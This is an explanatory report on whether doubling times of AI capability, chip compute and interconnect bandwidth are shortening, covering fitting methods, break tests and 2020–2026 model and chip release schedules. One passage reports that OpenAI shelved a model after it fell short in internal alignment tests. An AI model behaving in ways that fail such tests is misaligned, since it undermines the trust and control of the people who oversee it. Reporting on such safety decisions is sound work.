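# Are the doubling times of AI capability, compute density and interconnect bandwidth getting shorter, and what would show a slowdown?

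## What is said to be doubling, and what a shorter doubling time means

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on doubling times, the number of months or years a quantity takes to double. Forecasters mostly apply them to capability, compute density and interconnect bandwidth. Capability is how well AI systems perform, for instance how long a task they can finish without help. Compute density is how much arithmetic hardware can do each second per unit of something scarce, which may be a chip, a square millimetre of silicon, a watt of power or a rack (a cabinet of machines in a data centre). Interconnect bandwidth is how much data can travel between chips each second. Some forecasters also argue that the doubling times are getting shorter, which would mean that the yearly percentage growth is rising.

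Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, began the practice of describing progress by doubling times in 1965, when he observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about once a year. The trade press has since used "Moore's law" more loosely. For example, Semiconductor Engineering's *GenAI's Breakneck Pace Is Reshaping The Semiconductor Industry* says the "performance" of generative AI doubles every six months, calls this "Hyper Moore's Law", and adds that some chipmakers expect to double or triple performance every year for a decade. Doubling every six months means fourfold growth each year, which is faster than those chipmakers expect, and "performance" probably means different things for an AI model and a chip. Nobody can test such a claim without knowing which quantity doubles, in what unit and over which years.

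### How chips, memory, links and algorithms fit together

An AI chip is basically a core that does arithmetic, attached to a stack of fast memory. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* describes Google's AI chip this way. The core multiplies and adds numbers that have a fractional part, and engineers count each multiplication or addition as one floating-point operation, or FLOP. (European Union law, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines the term more broadly, to include "any mathematical operation or assignment" on such numbers.) FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, so it measures speed, while a FLOP count measures an amount.

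*All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, explains what limits that speed. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so one trillion FLOP takes it about a millisecond at best. Speed also depends on number precision, which is how many bits the chip uses for each number. With 8 bits instead of 16, a chip can typically do about twice as many operations per second, so anyone who compares an old chip's 16-bit speed with a new chip's 8-bit speed will find a doubling that comes from lower precision rather than better hardware.

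The core also has to wait for data from memory. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can read from its attached memory, about 3.35 trillion for the H100. Dividing the H100's FLOP/s by its memory bandwidth shows that it can do roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. The chip can usually calculate and read at the same time, so a job takes at least as long as the slower of the two. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers. For this work, the chip reads each of the model's numbers once and uses it for every token (word fragment) in the group it is processing, so the number of operations per byte is roughly the number of tokens in the group. An H100 is therefore limited by arithmetic when it processes 1,000 tokens at a time, but by memory bandwidth when it processes 100, and in that case doubling its FLOP/s without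 increasing its memory bandwidth would not make it finish sooner.

Large models need many chips, and splitting a job among chips shortens the calculation but requires them to exchange data. In one of the textbook's examples, two chips share a multiplication over a link that carries 45 billion bytes per second. The chips stay busy only if the job involves at least about 4,400 operations for every byte sent over the link. That is about 18 times the 240 operations needed for every byte read from memory on a chip of the same speed, so the link is the tighter constraint.

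Data centres have two sorts of link. The scale-up interconnect joins chips so closely that they work almost as one machine; Nvidia's version is NVLink. The scale-out network joins separate servers or racks into a larger cluster and, as SemiAnalysis' *Scale-up vs. scale-out networking* notes, usually gives each chip much less bandwidth. This difference matters for "mixture-of-experts" models, which divide their work among many specialised parts. When those parts sit on different chips, every chip has to exchange data with many others at once, and Nvidia warns that slow links can cancel the benefit of dividing the work. Nvidia sells the fast links, so this is partly a sales pitch, but the textbook's arithmetic supports the warning.

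Developers use this hardware to train models and then to run them. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) call training compute the best proxy available before a model's release for what it will be able to do. They also warn that capability has become less closely tied to the compute used in the first, main phase of training, partly because newer systems do more of their reasoning while they run.

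Better algorithms improve algorithmic efficiency, meaning that a developer needs less compute, and so less hardware, to reach a given level of performance. For example, OpenAI trained a model to follow instructions better and found that people preferred it to a predecessor a hundred times its size, according to *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

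The three quantities can therefore grow at different rates. Capability can improve faster while chips improve at their old pace, if developers buy more chips or find better algorithms. Chips can also get faster with little effect on capability, if memory or the links between chips limit how much of that speed developers can use.

### The formula, and why bigger gains are not acceleration

Suppose a quantity grows by a factor *g* every year. After *t* years it has grown by *g* to the power *t*, and it has doubled when that number equals 2. Taking natural logarithms (ln) of both sides gives *t* = ln 2 / ln *g* in years, or in months:

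doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.36× | 2.25 years | 4.7× |
| 2× | 12 months | 32× |
| 2.5× | 9 months | 98× |
| 3.3× | 7 months | 391× |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 100,000× |

Two readings are enough to estimate a doubling time roughly. If a quantity goes from 3 to 24 in 27 months, it has grown eightfold, which is three doublings, so the doubling time is nine months. Over five years, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows almost four times as much as one that doubles every nine months.

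The formula applies only to quantities for which "twice as much" has a meaning. These include FLOP/s, bytes per second and time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that an AI agent can complete at a stated success rate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score estimated from many benchmarks, has an arbitrary zero, so doubling a score has no meaning and a steady pace is a constant number of points per year.

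Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor every year, so the doubling time stays constant while the absolute gains increase. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year gains 1 in the first year and 512 in the tenth, which is more than in the previous nine years combined. Each year can therefore bring the largest gain so far without the doubling time getting shorter. If a quantity instead gains the same amount every year, its doubling time gets longer, even though the gains are steady. Starting at 100 and gaining 100 every year, it takes one year to double, then two, then four. Analysts therefore plot such data on a logarithmic axis, where every doubling takes up the same height. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and acceleration appears as an upward bend.

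### Four things that "faster" can mean

People who say that AI is moving faster may mean that companies release products more often, that each product is a bigger step, that capability has jumped once, or that the trend has become steeper. Only a steeper trend means a lasting fall in the doubling time.

If a chipmaker releases a new chip every 24 months, each four times as fast as the last, speed doubles twice in that time, or once every 12 months. If the company then moves to a yearly schedule on which each chip is only twice as fast as the one before, it releases chips twice as often, but speed still doubles every 12 months.

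| Month | Speed of the best chip, 24-month schedule | Speed of the best chip, 12-month schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 | 2 |
| 24 | 4 | 4 |
| 36 | 4 | 8 |
| 48 | 16 | 16 |

The doubling time is 12 months on both schedules. The yearly schedule gets half of each improvement to buyers a year sooner, but the growth rate is the same. Counts of record-breaking AI models can mislead in the same way, because more frequent releases alone can look like faster progress. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, allows for this in one version of its data by drawing a line from each record-setting model to the next and taking a value for every day.

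A larger speedup from one chip to the next does not by itself show a shorter doubling time. The doubling time is the time between releases divided by the number of doublings between them. If one chip is four times as fast as its predecessor after 24 months, and another is eight times as fast after 36 months, speed doubled every 12 months in both cases.

A one-off jump is harder to recognise, because for a while it does shorten the measured doubling time. Suppose a quantity doubles every 12 months and stands at 2 in month 12. It should reach 4 in month 24, but a new method adds one extra doubling just then, so it reaches 8. It then resumes its old pace and reaches 16 in month 36. Measuring from month 12 to month 36 gives three doublings in 24 months, or a doubling time of eight months, while measuring from month 24, after the jump, gives 12 months again. The quantity reaches every later level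 a year earlier because of the jump, but its underlying growth rate has not changed.

In spring 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos appeared to be ahead of trend on programming tasks. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers four explanations. The model might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount, which would bring future gains forward at a rate the company could not sustain. AI might also be learning general skills that would make later progress faster still, or be making Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd thought the fluke and the large training run were the most plausible, and proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend.

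On a logarithmic chart, a one-time jump leaves later readings a constant distance above the old trend line, while a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper, so later readings rise further and further above the old one. Both can happen together, so Epoch AI tried fitting separate lines to older models and to newer "reasoning" models, which allows for both a jump and a change in slope. One or two releases may not be enough to tell these cases apart, because a statistical test needs several readings after the change.

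A slope can also steepen once and then stay constant, which gives a shorter but fixed doubling time. If it keeps steepening, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the growth is superexponential.

### Slowdown and plateau

A slowdown means that the doubling time gets longer. The quantity still grows, unlike on a plateau. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) forecast a slowdown from a doubling every year to one every two years. His reason was that "circuit and device cleverness", which had contributed more than larger chips or finer lines, was close to its limit.

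Hobbs and colleagues build the same distinction into their scenarios for AI. If progress continues, the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling at a constant pace. If it slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, and if it accelerates, each takes 10% less time. If it stalls, task length doubles once more and then stops. They describe the 10% figure as relatively arbitrary, and the scenarios are illustrations, not predictions. Applied to an imaginary quantity whose next doubling takes ten months, the rules give these results:

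| Scenario | Length of successive doublings, in months | Growth after 20 months | Growth after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 10, then none | 2× | 2× |
| Slows | 10, 13, 16.9, 22… | 3.4× | about 15× |
| Continues | 10, 10, 10, 10… | 4× | 64× |
| Accelerates | 10, 9, 8.1, 7.3… | 4.4× | about 420× |

Even the slowing quantity grows about fifteenfold in five years, which few people would call a halt. After 20 months the slowing, steady and accelerating paths stand at 3.4, 4 and 4.4, and ordinary measurement error could easily hide gaps of that size. The doublings on the accelerating path shorten so quickly that their lengths add up to only 100 months, by which time the quantity would be infinite. No real quantity can do that, so a superexponential curve of this kind can fit a stretch of history but must eventually stop fitting.

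The frontier record, meaning the best value any system has reached by a given date, stays level between releases even when growth is steady. For example, the chipmaker on the 24-month schedule offers the same top speed for two years at a time, even though its doubling time is 12 months throughout. A flat record starts to suggest a plateau only when it has lasted clearly longer than the usual release interval.

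## How to fit a doubling time and test whether it has changed

A frontier record rises in steps, so a doubling time calculated from two readings depends heavily on whether each falls just before or just after a release. Analysts get a steadier estimate by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of many readings and converting its slope into a doubling time with an uncertainty interval. To test for a change, they also fit a line whose slope can change once, then compare how well the two lines predict readings not used in either fit.

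### From a list of releases to a doubling time

Frontier records show how good the best system is, which is what most people want to know, but they discard most of the data. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* began with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, and only 17 of them set a record. A lucky overestimate also has a lasting effect on such a series, because later models must beat the inflated score before they count. Using all releases gives many more points, but it mixes flagship models with small, cheap ones, so the slope can change just because companies release more small models. One developer's main releases are easier to compare with each other, but there are few of them, and they miss any progress made by a rival that takes the lead. Trying more than one series is therefore sensible. Epoch AI did this in April 2026, and its main conclusions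 held across four versions of the data.

Base-2 logarithms are convenient because one unit is one doubling. The slope of the line is then the number of doublings per month, and the doubling time in months is 1 divided by the slope.

Taking logarithms treats every doubling as an equal step, which is less safe for time horizons than for FLOP/s. METR, a research non-profit, measures time horizons by giving AI agents software tasks that it has also timed people doing. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of these tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If an AI improved steadily, it would pass through the 2-to-30-minute range quickly, and growth in its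 time horizon would seem to speed up and then slow down. METR's published figures mostly avoid this problem because METR assumes that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian found that those figures closely track a general ability score, but that better estimates of the horizons themselves put some models' horizons outside METR's 95% intervals.

The usual way to fit the line is least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The method also gives an interval for the slope, and dividing 1 by each end gives the interval for the doubling time. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) does this for several AI trends. It reports that the training compute of leading models doubled every 5.3 months, with a 95% interval of 5.1 to 5.5, and that the number of parameters (the adjustable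 numbers inside a model) doubled every 8.9 months, with an interval of 7.2 to 11.6. The second interval extends further above the estimate than below it because, when the slope is shallow, a small change in it changes the doubling time a lot.

### Ten releases with a known change

Suppose a developer releases a model every 4 months for 3 years. Capability starts at 10 and doubles every 7 months until month 18, then every 4 months. The table shows the exact readings and a second set with measurement error added.

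| Month | Exact reading | Reading with scatter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 14.9 | 19 |
| 8 | 22.1 | 20 |
| 12 | 32.8 | 40 |
| 16 | 48.8 | 45 |
| 20 | 84.1 | 60 |
| 24 | 168 | 210 |
| 28 | 336 | 300 |
| 32 | 672 | 900 |
| 36 | 1,345 | 1,100 |

From end to end, the exact series doubles 7.07 times in 36 months, or once every 5.1 months. A straight line fitted to the ten logarithms also gives 5.1 months, and it looks like an excellent fit because it accounts for 98% of the variation. But its 95% interval, 4.6 to 5.7 months, excludes both of the true doubling times. The interval is misleading because the calculation assumes a constant doubling time.

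The first two readings lie above the line, those from month 12 to month 24 lie below it, and the last two lie above it again. Random error would not usually produce this pattern. Extending the line also increases the error. For month 48 it predicts 5,120, while continued doubling every 4 months would give about 10,760.

A line with one breakpoint has this form, where *t* is the month and *T* is the month of the break:

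log₂(reading) = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *T*)

The last term is zero before the break, so the slope is *b* at first and *b* + *c* afterwards. The analyst tries many values of *T*, fits *a*, *b* and *c* for each, and keeps the value with the smallest squared error. With the exact readings, this recovers the break at month 18 and the doubling times of 7 and 4 months.

The readings in the last column are typically about a quarter too high or too low. That is mild by the standards of real measurements. METR's estimate for the model Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, as *How to game the METR plot* points out. (Part of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and would move all models together, so it would not all appear as scatter around a line.) Even this mild scatter makes the break hard to date:

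| Break at month | Doubling time before (months) | Doubling time after (months) | Squared error left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 5.1 | 5.1 | 1.95 |
| 8 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 1.62 |
| 12 | 7.6 | 4.5 | 1.42 |
| 16 | 7.3 | 4.1 | 1.06 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 0.93 |
| 24 | 5.9 | 3.7 | 1.35 |
| 28 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.56 |

A break at month 20 fits best, but a standard F-test, which compares each date's leftover error with the best date's, doesn't reject any date from month 8 to month 28. Wherever the break is placed, growth is 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast after it as before, though this range doesn't include the error in the slopes themselves.

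Real data behave similarly. Epoch AI found that the best break in its 17 records was on April 8, 2024, when its capability index went from gaining 8.3 points a year to gaining 15.5. When it resampled the data at random and refitted the line each time, the 90% interval for the break ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The result also depends on how the analyst splits the data. When Epoch AI separated reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024, from the rest, it got 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others, a bigger ratio than the breakpoint gives.

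An uncertain break date is weak evidence about what caused the break. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* notes that the break in METR's data seems to fall in February or March 2024, months before the first reasoning model, and asks what else could explain it. But that model came out only about three weeks after the end of Epoch AI's interval, so the timing does little to show whether reasoning models were the cause.

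### Testing whether the bend is real

A line that can bend will always fit at least as well as one that cannot, so a fair comparison has to charge for the extra freedom. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this:

BIC = *n* × ln(squared error left over / *n*) + *k* × ln *n*

*n* is the number of readings and *k* is the number of values the analyst estimated from them. *k* is two for the straight line and four for the bent line, because the break date counts too. A lower score is better. For the scattered readings, the straight line scores −11.7 and the bent line −14.6. That difference gives odds of roughly four to one for a bend, which is far from conclusive. Epoch AI's evidence was only a little stronger, at 5.7 to one, and the bent line had the lower BIC in about 80% of its resampled datasets. Korenblit fitted a bent line to METR's data and gave it 64% of the weight against a straight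 one, calling the result "a lean, not a clear win".

The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow proposed in 1960, suits a break whose date the analyst fixed in advance for an outside reason, such as the launch of a new type of model. The original version tests whether separate lines before and after the date fit better than a single line. A version for joined lines tests only the change in slope. It divides the reduction in squared error by the average squared error that remains. For a break at month 18, this gives (1.95 − 0.97) / (0.97 / 7), or about 7.1, where 7 is the ten readings minus the three fitted values. The threshold at the 5% level is about 5.6 for so few readings, so the change is statistically significant.

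An analyst who chooses the date after looking at the data needs a higher threshold, because the largest value from many dates is more likely to be high by chance than the value from one date. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, worked out how large that value tends to be when nothing has changed. According to Andrews's corrected table of 2003, the 5% threshold for one changing coefficient in a large sample is about 3.8 when the date is fixed at the midpoint, but 8.7 when the analyst searches the middle 70% of the data. In the example, the search finds its largest value, 7.7, at month 20, which is below the 8.7 threshold. The same ten readings would pass the test if the analyst had named month 18 beforehand. Spotting a bend on a chart and then running a Chow test at that date is also a search, so the higher threshold applies.

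Andrews's thresholds are only a rough guide for AI trends. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) explains that the standard theory must be adapted for data with a trend, and that the tests can give too many false alarms when successive errors are strongly related. *Testing Parameter Stability* (O'Reilly and Whelan, 2005) found that the thresholds perform poorly in such conditions and used simulation to get better ones. For a series of AI models, the analyst can simulate thousands of steady trends with the same release dates and scatter, run the same search on each, and count how often it finds a bend as strong as the one in the real data.

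Tests for acceleration can produce many false alarms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that reports an acceleration whenever the slope after the best-fitting break is sufficiently steeper than the slope before it. On simulated data with no acceleration, the method reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. The paper therefore recommends using the method as a prompt for further investigation.

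A long series may have more than one break. *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1998) develops tests for that case, and *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) gives an efficient way to search for all the break dates together. Casini and Perron report that finding the breaks one at a time can fail when the data follow a trend, as data used to fit a doubling time do. Ten releases are too few for any of these methods. Searching only the middle 70% of a 36-month record also leaves out the last five months, which is often the period people are asking about.

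### Predicting readings that neither fit has used

The most direct way to compare the two lines is to fit both to the earlier readings and see which better predicts the later ones. When both are fitted to the first eight scattered readings, the straight line's predictions for the last two are typically off by a factor of 1.9 and the bent line's by a factor of 1.4.

An earlier cut-off, at month 20, reverses the result. The true doubling time has shortened by then, but only one reading follows the change, and it happens to be low. The best bent line through the first six readings has its break at month 4, with the doubling time lengthening from 3.4 months to 8.9. Its forecast for month 36 is 215, while the straight line's is 314 and the actual reading is 1,100. So a flexible curve can predict worse than a simple one when a change is recent. To avoid depending on a single cut-off, an analyst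 can fit the curves to an early stretch, score their predictions for the next six months, add one reading and repeat, as Epoch AI did when it compared eight curves.

### Errors that look like a change of pace

A doubling time fitted to too few points has a very wide interval. Suppose readings are typically off by a third and the true doubling time is 4 months. Three releases four months apart would give a 95% interval of about 2.6 to 9 months, even if the analyst knew the size of the scatter exactly. Five releases would narrow it to between 3.2 and 5.3 months. If the estimate changes a lot when the analyst leaves out one model, that is a sign of too few points.

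The starting point can distort the result just as much. If five releases come four months apart with a steady doubling time of 7 months, but the first reading is half what it should be, the fitted doubling time drops to 5.2 months. Anyone who starts the window at a disappointing release, or right after a long gap, risks this error. Moving the start by one or two releases reveals the error, because the estimate jumps back up.

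A one-off jump in the middle of a series has a similar effect. If the ten-release series had doubled every 7 months throughout, with one extra doubling between months 16 and 20, a straight line would give a doubling time of 5.5 months. The bent line doesn't fix this, because its two halves have to meet. Two separate lines would each give 7 months, and the gap between them would show the jump.

Least squares counts each reading equally, so periods with frequent releases get more weight. If the developer in the exact example had released a model every month from month 20 onwards, the straight line would have given a doubling time of 4.9 months instead of 5.1, even though the underlying growth was the same. Keeping one reading per quarter is a simple check. Filling in a value for every day also evens out the weights, but it turns ten readings into more than a thousand that are not independent,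 which makes the results of ordinary confidence intervals and break tests look far more certain than they should.

Mixing versions of a measure can create a false jump. If a revised test scored every model 50% higher from month 20 on, steady doubling every 7 months would look like doubling every 6.1. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, joining METR's older and newer results produces a visible bend roughly where the newer series starts. The join is probably not the only cause of the bend, since METR had already seen a possible change in doubling time from 7 months to 4 in its original series. An analyst can check for a false jump by scoring some of the same models on both versions, then adjust for the difference before joining the results.

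### Why different curves look alike

Exponential, superexponential and S-shaped curves can be almost identical for years. On a logarithmic scale, the simplest superexponential curve is a quadratic that steepens smoothly. Fitted to the ten scattered readings, it has a BIC of −13.7, too close to the bent line's −14.6 to choose between them. The two curves are within 4% of each other at month 36, but at month 60 the quadratic is about three times as high as the bent line.

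An S-shaped, or logistic, curve starts out as an exponential and levels off at a ceiling. Its absolute growth is fastest at the inflection point, which comes at half the ceiling. An exponential with the same start is only 12.5% higher than the S-curve three doublings before the inflection, counted at the original pace, 25% higher two doublings before it, and twice as high at the inflection itself. If measurements are typically off by 25%, the S-curve is hard to recognise until its absolute growth is close to its fastest.

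In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data and put the inflection in June 2025. The S-curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential, but the comparison measured errors in hours and minutes, whereas METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms. Without logarithms, a miss of 20 minutes on a 200-minute horizon counts 100 times as much as a miss of 2 minutes on a 4-minute one, so the latest models dominate the result. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is not fair.

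Later models are also evidence against that curve. Two leading models of spring and summer 2025, o3 and Grok 4, had time horizons of 91 and 110 minutes, according to figures Epoch AI took from METR. An inflection at about that height implies a ceiling of three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 reached nearly five hours that November, though the low end of its interval is well under the ceiling. METR's chart still showed exponential growth when it ended in May 2026. Ge and colleagues also proposed a second curve, which multiplies one S-curve for basic ability by another for reasoning. It stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so the chart ended too soon to distinguish this curve from the exponential.

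Forecasts depend heavily on which curve is chosen. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's data, and all four fit about equally well. The steady exponential reaches a time horizon of 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033, and the quadratic between July 2028 and March 2032, while a curve that levels off almost never reaches it. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* examines a forecasting model whose default setting makes each doubling take 8% less time than the one before. Changing that to a constant doubling time moves the predicted arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045.

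METR (2026) says there is little data on how superexponential future growth will be. In an exchange on *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, a forecaster whose published model includes such growth agrees that the evidence so far hardly distinguishes it from exponential growth. The forecaster includes it mainly for conceptual reasons. One such argument, which METR describes, is that an AI that could do everything people can do would have no upper limit on the length of the tasks it could do, so its time horizon would at some point have to grow faster than any exponential.

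## How often new frontier models and AI chips are released

Developers release frontier models and AI chips much more often than they did in 2022. OpenAI took 33 months to go from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but it made three main releases between February and April 2026. Nvidia used to launch a leading data-centre chip every two or three years and now launches one about every year. Both changes shorten the release interval, the time between one generation of a product and the next, regardless of how much the product improves.

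### Model releases since GPT-3

The number of releases depends on what counts as a release. For one of its data series, Epoch AI uses the mainline numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaves out minor variants. The table below follows a similar rule, and includes a smaller model, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when it was the developer's main step forward.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
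|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | GPT-3 (11 June 2020), GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT (30 Nov 2022) | – | – |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (14 Mar), GPT-4 Turbo (6 Nov) | Claude (14 Mar), Claude 2 (11 July), Claude 2.1 (21 Nov) | PaLM 2 (10 May), Gemini 1.0 (6 Dec) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (13 May), o1-preview (12 Sept) | Claude 3 Opus (4 Mar), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 June) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (15 Feb), Gemini 2.0 Flash (11 Dec) |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 (27 Feb), o3 (16 Apr), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5.1 (12 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sept), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 Mar), Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov) |
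| 1 Jan–9 June 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (5 Feb), GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr) | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Mythos Preview, restricted (7 Apr), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 June) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb), Gemini 3.5 Flash (19 May) |
| Rest of 2026 | GPT-5.6 (mid-2026), GPT-6 Astra (by Oct), GPT-6.2 Astra (mid-Nov) | Opus 5.5 (by Nov), Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) | Gemini 4 (autumn) |

The median interval between releases fell by more than half at all three companies. Each interval below is counted in the period in which it ended. The last period ends on 9 June 2026, just before the US government began to intervene in releases.

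| Median months between releases | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 6.9 |
| 2025 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| 1 Jan–9 June 2026 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

Each of these medians is based on two to five intervals, so a different choice of models can change it a lot. Anthropic's 2026 median rises from 1.4 months to 2.1 if the count includes only models that were the company's most capable at release. This excludes Opus 4.7 and 4.8, because Mythos Preview was already more capable.

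Counts that pool many companies give much shorter intervals. Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, counted flagship releases from seven developers and found that the average gap fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29, then 14, then 8 in the first half of 2026. An eight-day gap across seven developers is about one release per developer every 56 days, which is close to the medians above. Part of the fall also comes from newer developers joining the count, which shortens the pooled gap even if nobody works faster. (Segreto gives 29 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but that is roughly the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.)

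SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) compared five developers and found that two were releasing models more often over time and three were not.

### Why shorter intervals need not mean faster progress

Most releases do not advance the frontier. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* lists 223 releases by ten developers up to July 2026, and only 27 of them took the outright lead on benchmarks. The yearly total rose from 21 in 2023 to 84 in 2025, but cheaper or specialised models also count towards it.

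Version names are also marketing choices. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in eight and a half months, using five new version numbers. The two models are about 8 points apart on Epoch AI's capability index, a gain of about 11 points a year. That is slightly below the 14 a year that Epoch AI found for leading reasoning models. OpenAI was therefore releasing models faster than before while improving them at an ordinary pace. A count of version numbers can also miss improvements. In October 2024, Anthropic released a better version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name.

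The time between model releases is a poor predictor of how much capability improves. Gemini 2.5 Pro came more than three months after o1 and scored 2.0 points higher on Epoch AI's index, while o3 came a few weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored 2.4 points higher still. The uncertainty ranges of these scores overlap, so the gains are approximate, but nothing suggests that the longer wait brought the larger gain.

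Developers also work on several models at once. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, which is too little time to train a frontier model, so work on the two must have overlapped. Sometimes two names refer to the same underlying model, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which differ in their safeguards.

### Delays from safety tests and governments

A model can be ready well before its public release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026, citing its ability to find software vulnerabilities. A model of the same class, Fable 5, became publicly available 63 days later. A series based on public releases would therefore date this capability two months later than one that includes restricted releases, so an analyst needs to use one kind of date throughout.

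In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November instead. Because the gap in releases came from a safety decision, it isn't evidence that OpenAI failed to build a stronger model. It might still be a real slowdown in what users can get, especially if alignment problems keep growing with capability.

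The US government has also caused delays. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement for the government to see top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

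A fixed review period delays releases but affects the trend only temporarily. Suppose a developer that releases a model every 60 days starts having to wait 30 days for a review before each release. One interval grows to 90 days, and later ones return to 60. Users get each model 30 days later than they otherwise would, but after the one longer interval the doubling time is the same as before. Only reviews that keep getting longer, or that lead developers to do less work, would lengthen the doubling time permanently.

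OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra an average of about 2.3 months apart, compared with a median gap of 1.6 months earlier in the year. The company has said that its stricter safety requirements are slowing releases, but the average covers only three gaps, so the difference could easily be chance.

### Nvidia's yearly rhythm

A chip's "release" can mean at least three things: the company announces it, ships the first production units some months later, and then ships enough of them to matter for the industry's total computing power. The table gives all three dates for the main AI chips, also called accelerators. Google mostly rents out its accelerators, called TPUs, through its own cloud, so the second date for TPUs is when cloud customers could first use the chip, including in previews. The Google and AMD rows run to the end of 2025.

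| Chip | Announced | First shipments or access | In volume | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | May 2017 | by Sept 2017 | late 2017 | new design |
| Nvidia A100 | May 2020 | May 2020 | May 2020 | new design |
| Nvidia H100 | Mar 2022 | Oct 2022 | by Jan 2023 | new design |
| Nvidia H200 | Nov 2023 | mid-2024 | by Oct 2024 | upgrade |
| Nvidia B200 | Mar 2024 | late 2024 | by Jan 2025 | new design |
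| Nvidia GB300 | Mar 2025 | July 2025 | by Nov 2025 | upgrade |
| Nvidia Rubin | Jan 2026 | Aug 2026 | by Oct 2026 | new design |
| Google TPU v2 | May 2017 | Feb 2018 | not published | new design |
| Google TPU v3 | May 2018 | Oct 2018 | not published | new design |
| Google TPU v4 | May 2021 | May 2022 | not published | new design |
| Google TPU v5p | Dec 2023 | by Apr 2024 | not published | new design |
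| Google TPU v6e | May 2024 | by Dec 2024 | not published | new design |
| Google TPU v7 | Apr 2025 | Nov 2025 | not published | new design |
| AMD MI250X | Nov 2021 | Nov 2021 | 2022 | new design |
| AMD MI300X | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | early 2024 | new design |
| AMD MI325X | Oct 2024 | late 2024 | early 2025 | upgrade |
| AMD MI355X | June 2025 | June 2025 | late 2025 | new design |

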